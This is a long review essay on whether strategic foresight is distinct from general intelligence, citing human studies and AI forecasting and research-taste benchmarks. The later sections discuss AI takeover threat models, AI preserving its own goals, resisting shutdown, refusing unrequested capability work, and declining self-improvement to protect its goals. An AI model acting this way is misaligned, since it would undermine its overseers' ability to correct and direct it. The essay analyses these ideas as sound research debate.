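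*Learning Strategic Representations* (Heshmati and Csaszar, 2023) examined whether a strategy course improves this kind of foresight. The researchers had 2,269 business students watch short videos in which real start-ups asked for money. The students set an interest rate for each company and listed its pros and cons. At the start of the course they saw one company that later succeeded and one that later failed, and near the end another such pair. A student was right if she set a higher rate for the company that later failed.

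Heshmati and Csaszar found that students' accuracy rose by 7 percentage points after adjusting for differences between students and between companies. Unadjusted accuracy was 69% at the start and 68% at the end. Some adjustment is necessary because the mix of videos changed between the two sessions. But the study had no control group and used only four start-ups, so it is modest evidence that foresight can be taught. The students' confidence rose by 0.51 standard deviations, more than three times as much as their accuracy.

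The number of aspects that students considered hardly rose, and its correlation with accuracy was −0.02. One right or wrong answer per session is a very noisy measure of a person's foresight, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding. The noise may also explain why scores on the GMAT, an entrance test for business schools, correlated with accuracy at only 0.07. But students with higher GMAT scores gained more from the course, as the reductive view predicts.

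The evidence on experience is less encouraging. Peterson and Wu (2021), in *Entrepreneurial Learning and Strategic Foresight*, studied 314 founders who had crowdfunded a total of 722 hardware projects. With each further project, founders allowed themselves 8.4 more days to deliver but missed the promised date by 39.6 more days.

Peterson and Wu's explanation is that founders also learn what they could add to the next product. If every part of a product affects every other, five parts have 20 links, counting each direction separately, and six parts have 30. A sixth part therefore creates ten new ways for something to go wrong. One company that added packaging to a light-up mask had to use a separate plant for the packing, arrange transport and hire a contractor who spoke the right language. The first batch was poor, and correcting and repacking it took another month.

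These founders' forecasts got worse partly because they set themselves harder problems, which forecasters in a tournament can't do, so the founders didn't necessarily become worse judges. A founder who made the same mask five times would probably learn to predict the delivery date very well, but might sell fewer masks each time. To know whether a founder's judgement had improved, we would have to know whether a better product was worth the delay. The 11 founders whom Peterson and Wu interviewed all preferred delivering late to dropping a promised feature, and the paper mentions Musk as another example.

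So accuracy is a poor guide to foresight when people choose their own projects, unless someone adjusts for difficulty. But the founders did make a mistake. Their previous product had usually taken longer than they expected, so they could have known that a more complicated one would too. Founders whose last project had run very late were less late the next time. If the delay had been as long as the original schedule, the next delay was about 22 days shorter. They may have learned from the experience, although people tend to do better after an unusually bad project anyway.

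### When the best forecasters missed

Todd has since checked his own and other people's conclusions against 18 months of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most people's forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September.

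The experts' lead over the superforecasters is evidence that knowledge of a field matters more than general skill at forecasting, but the experts still made large mistakes. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems.

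The company heads' forecasts were the most accurate, but they could see how their unreleased models were performing. Comparing them with superforecasters is not a fair test of judgement by Friedman and Zeckhauser's standard, because the two groups didn't have similar information. Company heads also have a commercial reason to promise fast progress whatever they see, and in this period such promises happened to be roughly right.

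Another explanation is that superforecasters rely too much on base rates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied them, advises people to start with how often similar things have happened, and then adjust for the details of the case. But in early 2025 forecasters had more than one base rate to choose from. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and nobody knew whether this would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Forecasters need something other than base rates to decide which part of the past to use. The same caution served forecasters well on other questions, since most correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

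The misses may also share one cause, which is that forecasters underestimated how quickly AI models would improve. Test scores, revenue and mathematical discoveries all rose partly because of that improvement, so anyone who underestimated it would miss on all three. Suppose a forecaster gave progress this fast a 20% chance. If five questions all depended on it, then by her own estimate she had a 20% chance of missing all five. If the questions were independent, each with a 20% chance of a miss, that probability would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The results from eighteen months of AI progress are therefore closer to a test on one hard question than to a tournament, and they are weak evidence of how superforecasters and experts compare in general.

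The timing of Todd's count exaggerates the pattern slightly. He published it in October, but many of the forecasts were for the end of December. A forecast that was too low can be proved wrong as soon as AI passes the predicted level, while one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. This doesn't explain the largest gaps, such as 94% against 32%.

For someone deciding what to do, an underestimate matters only if it changes the decision. In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and several of the figures he gave for 2026 turned out to be too low. A reader who changed careers because of the article would probably have done the same if the figures had been right, perhaps a little sooner. A superforecaster could have had a better Brier score than Todd without ever asking whether AI should affect her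 own plans.

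## Whether foresight separates from general ability in AI systems

AI models offer a second way to test whether foresight is a separate ability, and they are in some respects easier to study than people. A researcher can give a model the same problem six times to see how much its results depend on luck. She can also have another system carry out the model's decisions, so that poor execution doesn't hide good judgement. She couldn't have the café owner negotiate the same lease six times, or have someone else carry out the engineer's career plan.

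### Why strategy might lag

Some writers expect AI to become good at coding and mathematics well before it becomes good at strategy. Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, argues that developers can only train what they can score. They can find out within minutes whether a program runs, but to score a long-term strategy, they would have to let the model act and wait years to see whether its goals had advanced.

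Lee also argues that natural selection had hundreds of thousands of years to improve people's judgement about how to live, but put little pressure on them to become good engineers, because once one person had invented the spear, everyone else could copy it. Lee compares engineering with mental arithmetic. The brain has enormous computing power, yet most people can't add 3,141,593 and 2,718,282 in their heads. If human engineering is nearly as inefficient, machines will overtake it easily, while human strategy will be harder to beat.

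This second argument seems weak, because our ancestors never faced choices like the one between a reservoir and a pipeline. Seth Herd, a commenter on the essay, also points out that people learn judgement mostly from stories of other people's successes and failures, and an AI can read far more of them than any person can. Lee replies that these stories are a biased sample, because people pass on those that are surprising or confirm their beliefs. But Lee concedes that a model with mediocre strategic instincts might still make very good decisions by thinking for much longer.

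Wei Dai mainly expects AI to lag in philosophy and is more cautious about predicting a lag in strategy. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, he says that feedback is scarce in both, but that strategy may be significantly easier to improve, partly because people have a clearer idea of what they are aiming for. On a podcast from the research group Forethought, he discussed whether models' philosophical and strategic skill will inevitably lag behind their coding, maths and science.

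*Mean Articulation Machines*, a March 2026 paper in the journal Strategy Science, gives a reason to expect a more lasting lag. It argues that language models detect and generate patterns in text and are sensitive to how often those patterns occur, so they handle some strategic tasks reliably but are fundamentally unsuited to others. If this is right, models should be good at giving standard advice and bad at thinking of options nobody has written about.

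A lag could mean that AI overtakes the best humans at strategy later than at coding, or that it improves more slowly at strategy than in general capability. Lee's prediction is about the first, but the second would be better evidence of whether foresight is a separate ability.

### Choosing experiments

AI research provides a good test of how well models choose among courses of action. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models open-ended research problems and measured how well they chose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the test problems secret, but published one they didn't use. The task is to select 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool ten times as large, in nine languages that count equally towards the score. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share would mean using the same Zulu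 pages more than four times, and a model would have to judge whether that is better than adding new pages in Chinese.

An ordinary test would measure this judgement and programming skill together, so a model could score poorly either because it chose a bad experiment or because it wrote faulty code for a good one. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore split the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model being tested, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher can't run experiments or see the code. Since every Researcher has the same Coder, differences in the results should come mostly from differences in what the Researchers asked for.

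For this to work, the Coder must not supply the judgement. A separate AI monitor checks that each description leaves no research decisions to the Coder, and another checks the Coder's reports. The Coder isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. The separation could still favour AI Researchers if models write instructions that suit another model, which would be more a skill at communication than at choosing experiments.

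Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks with the same Coder, and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard, so each model was compared with the best of about three people. Everyone had 40 hours of computing on a single chip and 120 hours overall. If an expert needs all 40 computing hours to reach her final score, and a model reaches the same score after 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 40 / 20 = 2.

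Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier is an average over only seven of the eight tasks, because Opus 5.5 refused the eighth, and multipliers often differed between tasks by a factor of ten or more. The result is good evidence that a model can choose experiments better than experts overall, but it doesn't show that the model has better judgement on every kind of problem.

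Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway through.

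Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the effect of feedback, using versions of four tasks in which the Researcher never saw its score or learned how they would calculate it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts might also have done worse under these conditions. But one would expect drops of this size if models' judgement depends heavily on quick feedback. The two multipliers fell by similar proportions, so there is no sign that the newer model depends less on feedback.

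Some evidence also supports Lee's suggestion that longer thought can make up for weaker instincts. Opus 5.0 used compute more efficiently at a higher reasoning effort setting. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its efficiency rose by a further 38%, although the uncertainty range includes no improvement. In these runs the model often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and conditions for stopping an experiment early, as a good human strategist might.

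### Thinking of new options

Opus 5.5 did well at finding a path to a goal someone else had set. *TastyBench* distinguishes choosing a good research problem from "tactical taste", which covers designing experiments and interpreting results. TasteVal measures only tactical taste, and the engineer might do very well at that.

The experiments the models proposed were also fairly conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Some followed a standard recipe and others combined or altered published methods, but none contained a component new to the literature. The classifier also found nothing new in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. This sounds like the failure that *Mean Articulation Machines* predicts, but the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their final submissions, 20% followed a standard recipe, 72%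 combined published methods and 8% altered one. Perhaps 40 hours of computing is too little for a new idea to succeed.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested option generation more directly. They gave six models research literature that ended in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the researchers' work but fell far behind them on concrete approaches. In the town's case, such a model might correctly suggest reducing demand for water but fail to suggest repairing the leaks.

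The comparison penalizes original ideas, because a proposal better than anything published in 2026 would count as a miss. It also measures one model against a community of researchers who try many things at once. Still, it is some evidence that models are weaker at the part of foresight that forecasting contests leave out.

Anthropic tested whether models can recognise good research proposals. Its benchmark, TASTE, contains 92 pairs of AI-safety research proposals, and the model has to identify which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, while Anthropic estimates that other researchers would pick it 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model's score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the gap is probably real.

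However, an exchange about *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong brought out a weakness in the comparison. The researchers, unlike the models, discussed their judgements with each other and revised them. Before this, they hardly agreed more often than chance. As Jaffe and Sherburn also note, the benchmark measures agreement with experts' preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have worked. If the experts are wrong about some pairs of proposals, a model with better judgement would lose points on them.

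### Picking ventures

In TasteVal, models were also slower to master prediction than choice. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked them to predict the scores. They measured each error relative to how much scores had been changing in that run. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least about 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Opus 5.5 may therefore resemble Omar, the adviser whose estimates were inaccurate but who still chose the best course.

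Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested people's and models' predictions about 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the projects launched after the models' training had ended. Every evaluator read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers published the predictions before the fundraising closed, so neither people nor models could look up the results.

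The language models compared every project with every other, once in each order, for a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. Each project's number of wins determined its rank. The human competitors were 346 managers, who judged a few pairs each, and three current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as investment banking and venture capital. These three each ranked all 30 projects by hand, on camera. The table shows some of the results.

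| Evaluator | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The best model, Gemini, clearly beat the managers. Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and the sample included only three investors. GPT-5 wrote the summaries, which may have helped the other GPT-5 models, but that can't explain why Gemini came first. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's ranking achieved alone.

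The result also depends on what counts as good judgement. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000, and the top five raised roughly 88% of all the money. The managers' top five picks raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's picks raised 50% as much. Like Bo, the investor with the worse Brier score in the earlier example, the managers were poor at ranking ordinary projects but picked out exceptional ones. However, the biggest project raised about 41% of the top five's money, so this measure depends heavily on one or two picks.

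Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only evaluation, and that other strategic skills, such as forming a new theory of a market, may be harder for AI. The models did not have to think of a venture or predict how rivals would respond to one. A Kickstarter campaign that raises a lot of money can also still deliver late, as the founders in Peterson and Wu's study usually did.

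### Models against superforecasters

Newer models have competed with much better human forecasters. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on topics such as share prices and armed conflict. Earlier in 2026, superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would catch up in November. Several systems had probably caught up by July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

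Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and haven't competed since. The newest models answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

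A live contest avoids this problem. The forecasting site Metaculus runs one in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions. In the scores below, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), zero means a tie and a negative number means the professionals were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
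| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). But when Wilson ranked everyone individually, four professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous season. The bots have therefore almost caught up with the professionals as a team, but the best individual forecasters may still be human.

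These results are more convincing than most earlier claims that AI could beat superforecasters, which relied on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions such claims because information about the outcome can leak into what the model reads. Live contests have also persuaded a former sceptic. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who has since worked with an AI forecasting company, wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, and de Neufville thought they were close to the best humans (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

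However, a model can score well on ForecastBench's market questions without independent judgement, because it is told the current market price and copying that price is a good strategy. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough results, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the median superforecaster.

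*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) finds that models add almost no information to the price of a busy market, and that two years of larger models have not changed this, while superforecasters added much more. If this holds up, it would be strong evidence that one kind of foresight does not simply rise with general capability. But the superforecaster result comes from a single round of questions. Busy markets also already reflect the views of many good forecasters, so there may be little left to add.

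It is also hard to tell how much of the foresight comes from the model. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI superforecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Cassi, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. People designed that process, so some of the skill is theirs. Human forecasters who did better after training or in a team also owed some of their skill to other people.

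Forecasting questions rarely ask what would happen if somebody acted differently, although anyone choosing a course of action needs to know this. Gong, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Ahead*, asked such questions about videos of traffic. They could check the answers by using the other vehicles' positions to calculate whether a different turn would have caused a crash. GPT-5 was right 93% of the time about whether the car would change lanes, but only 21% of the time about the effects of a manoeuvre the driver didn't make. GPT-5 is now an old model, and the questions covered at most the next 12 seconds, so the results illustrate the difference between the two skills better than they show what AI can do today.

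### Judging difficulty

A researcher could test whether a model can estimate difficulty by asking it before each task how likely it is to succeed and how long it will take, and then letting it try. The tasks would have to be hard enough for the model to fail often, because otherwise, as in Krsteski and Meyer's study, it could predict success accurately while judging difficulty poorly.

TasteVal doesn't fill this gap. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of experiments, they excluded those the Coder had failed to carry out. A model could therefore do well without being able to tell a workable experiment from an impossible one. When someone is choosing a plan, the most important thing to know is often whether it can be carried out.

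A simpler test would measure how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. A researcher could ask factual questions and allow the model to decline. She would then take the questions it didn't answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly instead of declining.

This guessing rate would be only indirect evidence about foresight, because it depends on how readily a model answers as well as on how accurately it estimates its chance of being right. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. Suppose two models each correctly estimate a 30% chance of being right on a question. If developers have trained one to answer when its estimate is at least 20% and the other only when it is at least 50%, the first will guess and the second will decline, even though their estimates are equally accurate.

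Recognizing what one doesn't know is also different from recognizing what one can't do. Someone may admit to not knowing the capital of Burkina Faso and still underestimate how long it will take to retile a roof. A model could likewise be cautious about facts and rash about plans. Even so, a high guessing rate matters to anyone who takes a model's advice, because they can't easily tell which of its confident statements are guesses.

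### Comparison with general capability

If foresight is just general ability plus knowledge, the models with the best general scores should also have the best judgement. In TasteVal they mostly do. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models' compute multipliers with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found that two straight lines (on a logarithmic scale) explained 95% of the variation. The lines join at GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A ten-point gain on the index went with a multiplier about 1.6 times as high before that release and about 4.5 times as high after it.

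Part of this apparent lag and rapid catch-up in judgement about experiments, relative to general capability, may come from how the multiplier works. Progress usually slows towards the end of a project. Suppose an expert scores 90 after ten hours and 100 after forty. A model that finishes on 90 gets a multiplier of 10 / 40 = 0.25, and one that finishes on 100 gets 1. An 11% higher score therefore quadruples the multiplier. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores without regard to computing time, they found steady growth, with a doubling about every 15 months and no clear change in December 2025.

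The close fit doesn't prove that the two abilities are the same either. The sample runs from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, so the two may correlate only because both improved over successive models, just as shoe size and reading ability correlate in children because both increase with age.

The venture tournament is more informative here because most of its models were available at the same time. Csaszar and colleagues compared the accuracy of 19 models with their scores on three standard tests. The correlation was about 0.57 with Humanity's Last Exam, 0.30 with a coding test, and 0.20 with a test of broad academic knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam poses expert-level problems that need several steps of reasoning. The Claude models ranked near the bottom of the language models in the tournament, although they were among the best on most common benchmarks.

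Measurement error probably lowers these correlations. When the researchers repeated the tournament with 26 new projects, the models' rankings in the two rounds correlated at only about 0.54. If that is the reliability of the foresight scores, Spearman's correction raises their correlation with Humanity's Last Exam to about 0.77 and with coding to about 0.41. Foresight would then be close to general reasoning but fairly distinct from coding, which fits the expectation that a model could be good at programming but poor at strategy. But with only 19 models, the uncorrected correlation with coding could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so coding may be as closely related to foresight as reasoning is.

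Models, like people, also seem to differ in which kind of judgement they are good at. Claude models did poorly at picking ventures in 2025, and a newer Claude model led at choosing experiments in 2026. The newer model might also be good at picking ventures, so only testing the same models on both tasks could show whether the two skills are separate.

So far, the predicted lag has not appeared in most tests whose answers are known quickly. By late 2026 the best model chose experiments more efficiently than experts, and bots were almost level with professional forecasters. AI has advanced further in mathematics, where it has solved open problems. But some events are close to random, which limits how accurate forecasters can be, and humans and bots may both be near that limit. The clearest signs of a lag are in proposing concrete ideas and recognising which ones are worth pursuing, where the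 tests compare models with human opinion or published work.

These results are also weak evidence against Lee's prediction that models will be poor strategists where feedback takes years, because researchers have mostly tested models where feedback takes hours or weeks.

### Plans that run for years

People and models can recover quickly from bad judgement on short tasks. A model that chooses the wrong course half the time but finds out the next day will, on average, make one mistake before it chooses correctly, and lose one day. A better judge, who is wrong only one time in five but needs two years to find out, will lose six months on average. In TasteVal, scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes and a whole attempt lasts at most five days. A good result may therefore come as much from trying things quickly and learning from them as from choosing well at the start.

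Forecasting contests have a similar limitation. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved so far, and that most of those concern the near future. A model that predicts next month's share prices as well as anyone might be much worse at judging where an industry will be in ten years. It might also be better than people at such long-range judgement, if it is less prone to wishful thinking. The scores so far don't show which is the case.

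In a long plan, other people also respond to what the planner does. A model's prediction about a Kickstarter project doesn't change how much the project raises. But if a café follows a model's advice and cuts its prices, the café across the road may cut its own, and the model has to foresee this. Csaszar and colleagues recommend testing models in such settings, and in settings where success depends on how well the organisation carries out its plan.

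A comment on *6 potential misconceptions about AI intellectuals* suggests recording a model's strategic advice now, having a highly trusted AI judge it in ten years, and letting people forecast the verdict in the meantime. The record would prevent anyone from rewriting the advice after the event. But the verdict would come long after the model was obsolete, and the outcome of one strategy over one decade is weak evidence about judgement, as Friedman and Zeckhauser's study of presidents showed.

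Developers could get results sooner by training a model only on text written before, say, 1990. They could then ask it to advise hundreds of companies and governments of that time, and compare its advice with what happened over the following decades. The outcomes wouldn't be in its training data, and thousands of its predictions could be checked immediately. But if the model recommended something a company didn't do, nobody could check how it would have turned out. A model trained on so much less text might also give poor strategic advice simply because it lacked information.

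## What depends on the choice of definition

Nobody has properly tested whether AI systems can judge plans that run for years, so people tend to infer the answer from tests that are easier to run. Calling a system "intelligent" makes this inference look safer than it is. For example, it seems natural to assume that a system that can prove theorems no mathematician could prove would also notice when a plan was likely to end in disaster.

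### One word in two senses

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. This system solves extremely hard problems.
2. Anything that solves extremely hard problems is highly intelligent.
3. Highly intelligent agents see where their actions lead.
4. So this system sees where its actions lead.
5. An agent that sees where its actions lead will avoid a ruinous course.
6. So this system will avoid a ruinous course.

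If "intelligent" means general ability, step 2 is true more or less by definition, but step 3 needs evidence, and the modest correlations from forecasting tournaments give it little support. If "intelligent" means foresight, step 3 is true more or less by definition, but the engineer is a counterexample to step 2. Using the first sense in step 2 and the second in step 3 to reach step 4 is the jingle fallacy.

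Step 5 has a different fault because it uses "ruinous" without specifying for whom. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* points out that two minds that are extremely good at predicting the world will make similar predictions, but two that are extremely good at steering through it may aim for quite different outcomes. Suppose a town's AI system has the sole aim of keeping the water behind a dam at a fixed level, and the easiest way to do this is to open the gates and flood the houses below. A system with perfect foresight would know that people will drown, but their deaths enter the formula p(*a*)V − c(*a*) only if the system aims to avoid them.

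The dam example comes from Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Pinker thinks such scenarios refute themselves because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains, "yet so imbecilic" that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He regards the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals as part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

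Pinker is probably right that a system able to rewire brains would understand what its instructions meant. But choosing well among conflicting goals protects the people below the dam only if their safety is one of the system's goals. Pinker writes earlier in the same essay that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", so a brilliant system could still lack this goal.

People also make the opposite mistake. They see a system choose a foolish plan, call it unintelligent, and conclude that it can't do anything difficult or dangerous. The meaning of "unintelligent" has shifted from lacking foresight to lacking general ability. Even if the engineer's lawsuit was stupid, the engineer can still be trusted with gearboxes. Similarly, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes large gaps in the Claude models' judgement about which goals to choose, but also reports that one of them,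 Mythos Preview, found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks.

### The same charge against the other side

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) also argue that the standard argument that AI endangers humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first is true of general intelligence, which is human intelligence taken further, and the second is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goals one has been given. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a system that far surpassed people in every respect should be able to do so too,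 and might abandon a murderous goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips might consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs some standard of "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. It will therefore nearly always keep its goal. It would switch if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the system changed its goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return, because switching would then result in more paperclips.

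Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. An intelligent system can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and it rejects the idea because it is intelligent. A system that cares only about winning at Go could consider whether killing everybody has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, it would conclude that killing everybody does not, provided it wins just as many games either way.

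Defining intelligence as foresight favours Häggström, since foresight doesn't include judging which goals are worth having. Defining it as practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense favours Müller and Cannon. But we can't work out from a definition how a real system will behave. Häggström grants that people may have no final goals, and if an AI system also has none, it may have no fixed standard for rejecting a new goal.

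### Doing without the word

One way to avoid the ambiguity is to let nothing depend on the word "intelligence". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses it loosely for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and invites readers who object to substitute the list. His argument relies instead on three properties that he defines separately:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
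- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model is good enough to represent what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people and its surroundings.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans ahead but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

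Strategic awareness is narrower than foresight. A system might know what extra computing power would do for it and still be bad at choosing between a reservoir and a pipeline. Foresight also doesn't require agentic planning. A model that writes an excellent business plan on request, but doesn't use it to choose its own actions, isn't a planner in Carlsmith's sense. It could still have good foresight, as a human adviser can.

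### Making AI systems notice the danger

Wei Dai also treats these abilities as separate in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026). He proposes making AI systems more strategically competent so that they recognise the danger of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors, which then design better ones. Competent systems might realise that they were not yet good enough at philosophy, strategy or alignment (giving an AI system the goals its makers intend) to continue safely, and so support a pause.

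Dai doesn't assume that a system brilliant at mathematics will notice the danger, or that one that does will take humanity's side. He warns that if AI systems of roughly human level are misaligned, meaning they have goals their makers didn't intend, the work could backfire by helping them take over. He therefore offers the idea to people who are fairly confident about those systems but worried about what comes later.

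Some invented figures show how confident they would need to be. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if nobody works on strategic competence. The work lowers it to 10% if the systems are aligned, but raises it to 60% if they are not. If *q* is the probability that they are aligned, the work reduces the overall risk only when

0.2*q* > 0.3(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 0.6. If misaligned systems would be dangerous enough to take over without any help, the work would do less harm and the required confidence would be lower.

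Other writers have suggested that AI systems should refuse to work on making AI more capable. Dai objects that the systems may not be strategically competent enough to refuse, just as many people are not refusing now. He also argues that a refusal nobody asked for is itself a form of misalignment, which companies could probably train away. He would rather have AI systems persuade and advise people, who would then arrange the pause with them.

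One commenter on the post objected that many people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't coordinate the rest of the world. The commenter expects AI systems to differ mainly in having more influence, and expects that if they ever succeed in refusing to build it, it will usually be because they have taken over. Cassandra had the same problem, since better foresight would not have made anyone believe her. Dai's answer depends on AI systems being more persuasive than the people who have already tried, which is a separate ability from foresight.

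Another worry in the discussion is that developers will succeed in training systems to underestimate the risks of making AI more capable. A system could then keep all its skill at mathematics while losing its judgement on the subject where Dai most needs it. If strategic competence instead rises with general capability, as Goldhaber expects, special work on it may add little. Anthropic mentions a similar hope, without proposing any such work, when it says that models building their own successors could be "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they can't solve alignment. The models would need good aims as well as foresight to do that.

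Another commenter guesses that an AI system could improve itself greatly with little danger to itself. If so, a system with excellent foresight and no concern for people would have no reason to stop improving itself.

### Which ability comes first

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that such a system would usually have a reason to stop. A more capable successor could have different goals and compete with the original for resources, so it threatens the original much as superhuman AI threatens people.

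Training a successor on the original system's reward would not reliably prevent this. Suppose developers reward a system for making paperclips, and it makes them by bending metal. It may come to care about bending rather than paperclips. A successor trained on the same reward may discover that casting paperclips is faster, and come to care about casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first system would see it as a failure. Salib says the argument doesn't require AI systems to have real fears or desires, as long as they act as if they do.

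In Salib's account, whether a system will improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved version with its current goals.

- **Recognising risk, then self-improvement, then alignment.** The system understands the danger before it can do anything to its own design. Later it becomes able to build a better successor, but it declines, because it can't make the successor share its goals. It then has to solve alignment without first becoming more capable, which could take a long time.
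- **Self-improvement, then alignment, then recognising risk.** The system starts improving itself as soon as it can, unaware that this could be dangerous. By the time it is able to recognise the danger, it can already give its successors its own goals, so the danger to it has passed. It never pauses.

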